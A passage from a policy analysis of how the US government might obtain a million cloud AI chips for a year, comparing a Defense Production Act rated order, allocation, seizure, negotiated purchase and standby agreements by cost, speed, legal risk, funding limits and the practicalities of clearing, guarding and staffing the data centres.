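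The court would probably stop the seizure altogether, because the main precedent is the steel seizure case. But Truman held the mills for 55 days, because the appeals court let him keep them while he appealed. If a president held the fleet for as long, government researchers could do almost two months of work on it. If the government also copied the AI companies' models meanwhile, a judge could order it to delete them but could not be sure that every copy was gone.

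Compensation would be uncertain too, because courts have doubted that an owner can recover the value of property that officials took without legal authority. This doubt would help the provider get an injunction, since judges are less willing to let a seizure continue when the owner might not be compensated later. Customers who lease particular machines could join the case, and might claim compensation if the seizure turned out to be lawful.

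### What the hire would cost

One million H100-equivalents running all year provide 8.76 billion chip-hours. Hiring them would cost $17.5 billion at $2 an hour, roughly the market rate for an H100 at the start of 2026. With the 30% increase that Epoch AI estimated in May, the rate would be $2.60 an hour and the total $22.8 billion.

| Price per H100-equivalent per hour | Hire for a year | H100-equivalents $750 million would hire | H100-equivalents $2 billion would hire |
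|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60, from the earlier $4 per Blackwell chip | $14.0 billion | 54,000 | 143,000 |
| $2.00, the starting assumption | $17.5 billion | 43,000 | 114,000 |
| $2.60, after the 2026 price increase | $22.8 billion | 33,000 | 88,000 |
| $5.00, Amazon's public rate for reserved H200 chips, January 2026 | $43.8 billion | 17,000 | 46,000 |

An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100 but more memory. Customers who commit to large fleets usually pay much less than Amazon's public rate, so $2.60 is a more realistic price for the order. The government could build an equivalent fleet for about $32 billion. Hiring one for a year would cost about 70% of that, and the main benefit would be not having to wait for the fleet to be built.

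The last two columns show what the Defense Production Act Fund could rent at its current carry-over limit of $750 million and at the $2 billion limit in H.R. 7688. But the fund would not normally pay for a rated order, because it exists for the loans, purchases and subsidies in Title III. A priority rating comes with no money, so the agency that places the order pays from its own appropriation, in this case probably the Pentagon's budget for operations or research.

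Until 11 December that budget is especially tight. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the stopgap law keeps most programmes at their 2026 level. The text in the Congressional Record also forbids the Pentagon to start any project that had no funding in fiscal 2026. Officials therefore could not hire computing capacity as a new project, and if they treated it as part of an existing cloud programme, they would have to pay for it from last year's budget for that programme. Congress made an exception of up to $2.853 billion for national security systems, enough to hire about 125,000 H100-equivalents for a year at $2.60 an hour each, but that money is in an account for buying equipment and might not cover hired computing time.

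Congress could appropriate the money separately, but it may not act quickly, even during a war. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress adjourned for the elections without settling a $67 billion request for operations against Iran. It also describes a growing risk that the Pentagon will spend the whole fiscal year on stopgap funding. The Pentagon's pending requests for 2027 include $17.5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme, the same amount the hire would cost at two dollars an hour. Democrats are preparing to take control of both chambers and have promised close oversight of Pentagon contracts, so an order this large would attract hearings.

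If a court ruled that a seizure was a taking and awarded compensation, the money would come from a different budget, the Judgment Fund, which is a permanent appropriation for judgments against the government. The president could therefore commit the Treasury to paying billions of dollars without asking Congress first, which gives judges one more reason to be wary of a seizure that Congress had not authorised.

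### Who could claim for lost customers

Under a rated order, the government would owe the contract price and nothing extra for customers who left. After a lawful taking, the provider could cite Kimball Laundry to claim the value of its customer base during the year. It would have to avoid counting the same loss twice, since the market rent for chips already includes a cloud company's normal profit on them.

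The provider could more plausibly claim lost profit on other services that the same customers would have bought. Suppose they would have spent an additional amount equal to 20% of their chip bill on storage and databases, and the provider would have kept 30% of that as profit. It would lose about $1.4 billion in the year, bringing the total bill to about $24 billion. If many customers stayed away after the year ended, the provider would probably have to bear that further loss itself.

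Some AI companies would lose more directly. Suppose one had leased all one million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each before prices rose to $2.60. Its lease would be worth 60 cents an hour per chip more than it paid, or about $5.3 billion over the year. If the government took the lease along with the chips, the company could claim that amount, and the owner's share of the market rent would fall by the same amount. Under a rated order, the company would probably get nothing, while the provider replaced a customer paying $2 with one paying $2.60. The provider might then have little reason to fight the order, leaving its customers to object on their own.

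### Emptying the machines

The order can give several delivery dates, so the Pentagon could take the chips in stages. Suppose the provider has 100,000 H100-equivalents in reserve, 300,000 with customers who accept interruption, 200,000 with customers who pay by the hour, and at least 400,000 under long reservations. It could release the reserve and the interruptible chips within hours. Customers who pay by the hour might get a few days to finish their work. Chips under long reservations would take much longer to release, because customers have built products that depend on them and might find no others to rent.

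In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, and Parler was offline for five weeks. Few companies were willing to host Parler, whereas most displaced AI customers would find willing suppliers that had no spare chips. The file-storage company Dropbox spent about two and a half years moving most of its data off Amazon's cloud. Inference customers should be able to move faster, because a model's parameters take up far less space than millions of people's files. It would be reasonable to allow a month for the first 600,000 H100-equivalents and three months for the rest, though hospitals might need longer.

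An order for AI chips would mostly disrupt AI products and leave ordinary websites running, because it would not take the databases that those websites depend on. When a central database service stopped working in Amazon's Virginia region in October 2025, banks, games and messaging apps had problems for about 15 hours. But customers could not wait a year for the chips the way they could wait for Amazon to fix the database.

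The provider would have to clear the machines before handing them over. Switching a chip off erases its working memory, but the servers' drives would still hold copies of models and customer files. If the drives are encrypted, the provider can make them unreadable in minutes by destroying the keys. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from giving the government the contents of customers' files without a warrant or other legal process. The provider should therefore finish the erasure before any official gets administrative access, which would be very difficult in a sudden seizure.

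Clearing the machines at the end of the year could be harder. The government would probably destroy any drives that had held classified data, and engineers would have to check the firmware on the chips and network cards for changes. The fleet would fill about 5,600 racks, so this might take weeks. The contract should require the government to pay rent until the provider can use the machines again.

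### Securing and running the fleet

The Pentagon would do better to take whole buildings than a few racks in each. Soldiers could guard a building within a day, but they could not easily separate military racks from a bank's racks in the same hall. Emptying whole buildings would also displace some customers whose chips the government did not need. Approval for classified work would take longer than posting guards, so the project would probably have to start with unclassified research and move the sensitive parts in later.

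Under a rated order, the provider would keep operating the machines and paying its technicians, but the order could not stop them from resigning. A gigawatt site needs perhaps a few hundred permanent technicians, so the provider could afford retention bonuses. Soldiers could not easily replace the technicians, because they do not know the provider's cooling equipment or its software for assigning work to chips. A seizure would make resignations more likely, especially if officials removed foreign staff in the first week.

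The project would then need a model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy that in 80 seconds. Getting permission would take longer, because the cloud provider often has no right to hand over an AI company's parameters. The Pentagon would need an agreement with that company or a second, much more doubtful order. The Pentagon could start with a freely available model and bring in its own research software, but the provider's software might also need new licences.

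The government should exclude the 200,000 H100-equivalents abroad from the order. American priorities do not apply there, and a country such as France could requisition local machines for itself. The provider could still use its foreign sites for customers displaced in the United States, if those sites had room and the customers could legally send their data abroad. The Pentagon might pay for that, because the provider would have to cut off fewer customers if some moved willingly.

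### Buying the capacity or reserving it in advance

The government could simply negotiate to rent the chips. Procurement law lets an agency skip competition in cases of unusual and compelling urgency, normally for contracts of up to a year, and the provider could start work before the two sides agreed on a final price. The Pentagon already has a joint cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but its $9 billion ceiling is far below what renting the chips would cost.

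If the Pentagon could not displace customers, it would have to pay them to leave. At 30% above the market price, the year would cost $29.6 billion, and the provider could use the extra $6.8 billion to buy back reservations. The customers who valued their chips least would sell first, so a video-generation company would probably give up its machines before a hospital did, which a rated order would not guarantee. A purchase would also be much safer legally, although a rival provider could protest to the Government Accountability Office, and a protest normally halts the work unless the agency declares it urgent. The stopgap law's ban on new projects would also apply to a purchase.

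The times and costs below are rough estimates that use the $2.60 price.

| Route | First chips | Full million | Cost | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order | 2–4 weeks | 3–4 months | $22.8 billion | Low for priority, moderate for quantity |
| Allocation | 1–3 months | 4–6 months | $22.8 billion, plus any pay for idle chips | High for one provider, moderate if shared |
| Seizure | Hours | Probably never, because of an injunction | About $24 billion for a full year | Very high |
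| Negotiated purchase | Days to weeks | 3–6 months | $23–30 billion | Low |
| Standby agreement, once signed | Hours | 1–3 months | $22.8 billion, plus yearly fees | Low |

A standby agreement would be fastest in a crisis, but the government would have to sign it long before. The munitions agreement had already taken about nine months of work by June. If several providers wanted to plan together under the Act's antitrust protection, the president would first have to make a finding like the one he made for munitions. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, he found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". On the reserve air fleet's terms, this provider would pledge 40% of its capacity, or 800,000 H100-equivalents, so the Pentagon would need a second company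 to reach a million.

If the providers accepted a standby fee of 5% of the yearly hire, or about $1.1 billion, six years of fees would cost about as much as the $6.8 billion premium for buying in a crisis. The agreement would save money if the crisis came within six years. If it came later or never came, the government would have paid more for the certainty of getting chips in the first days. That may be worthwhile for the few thousand chips needed at once in a war, but it would be an expensive way to reserve a million for research.
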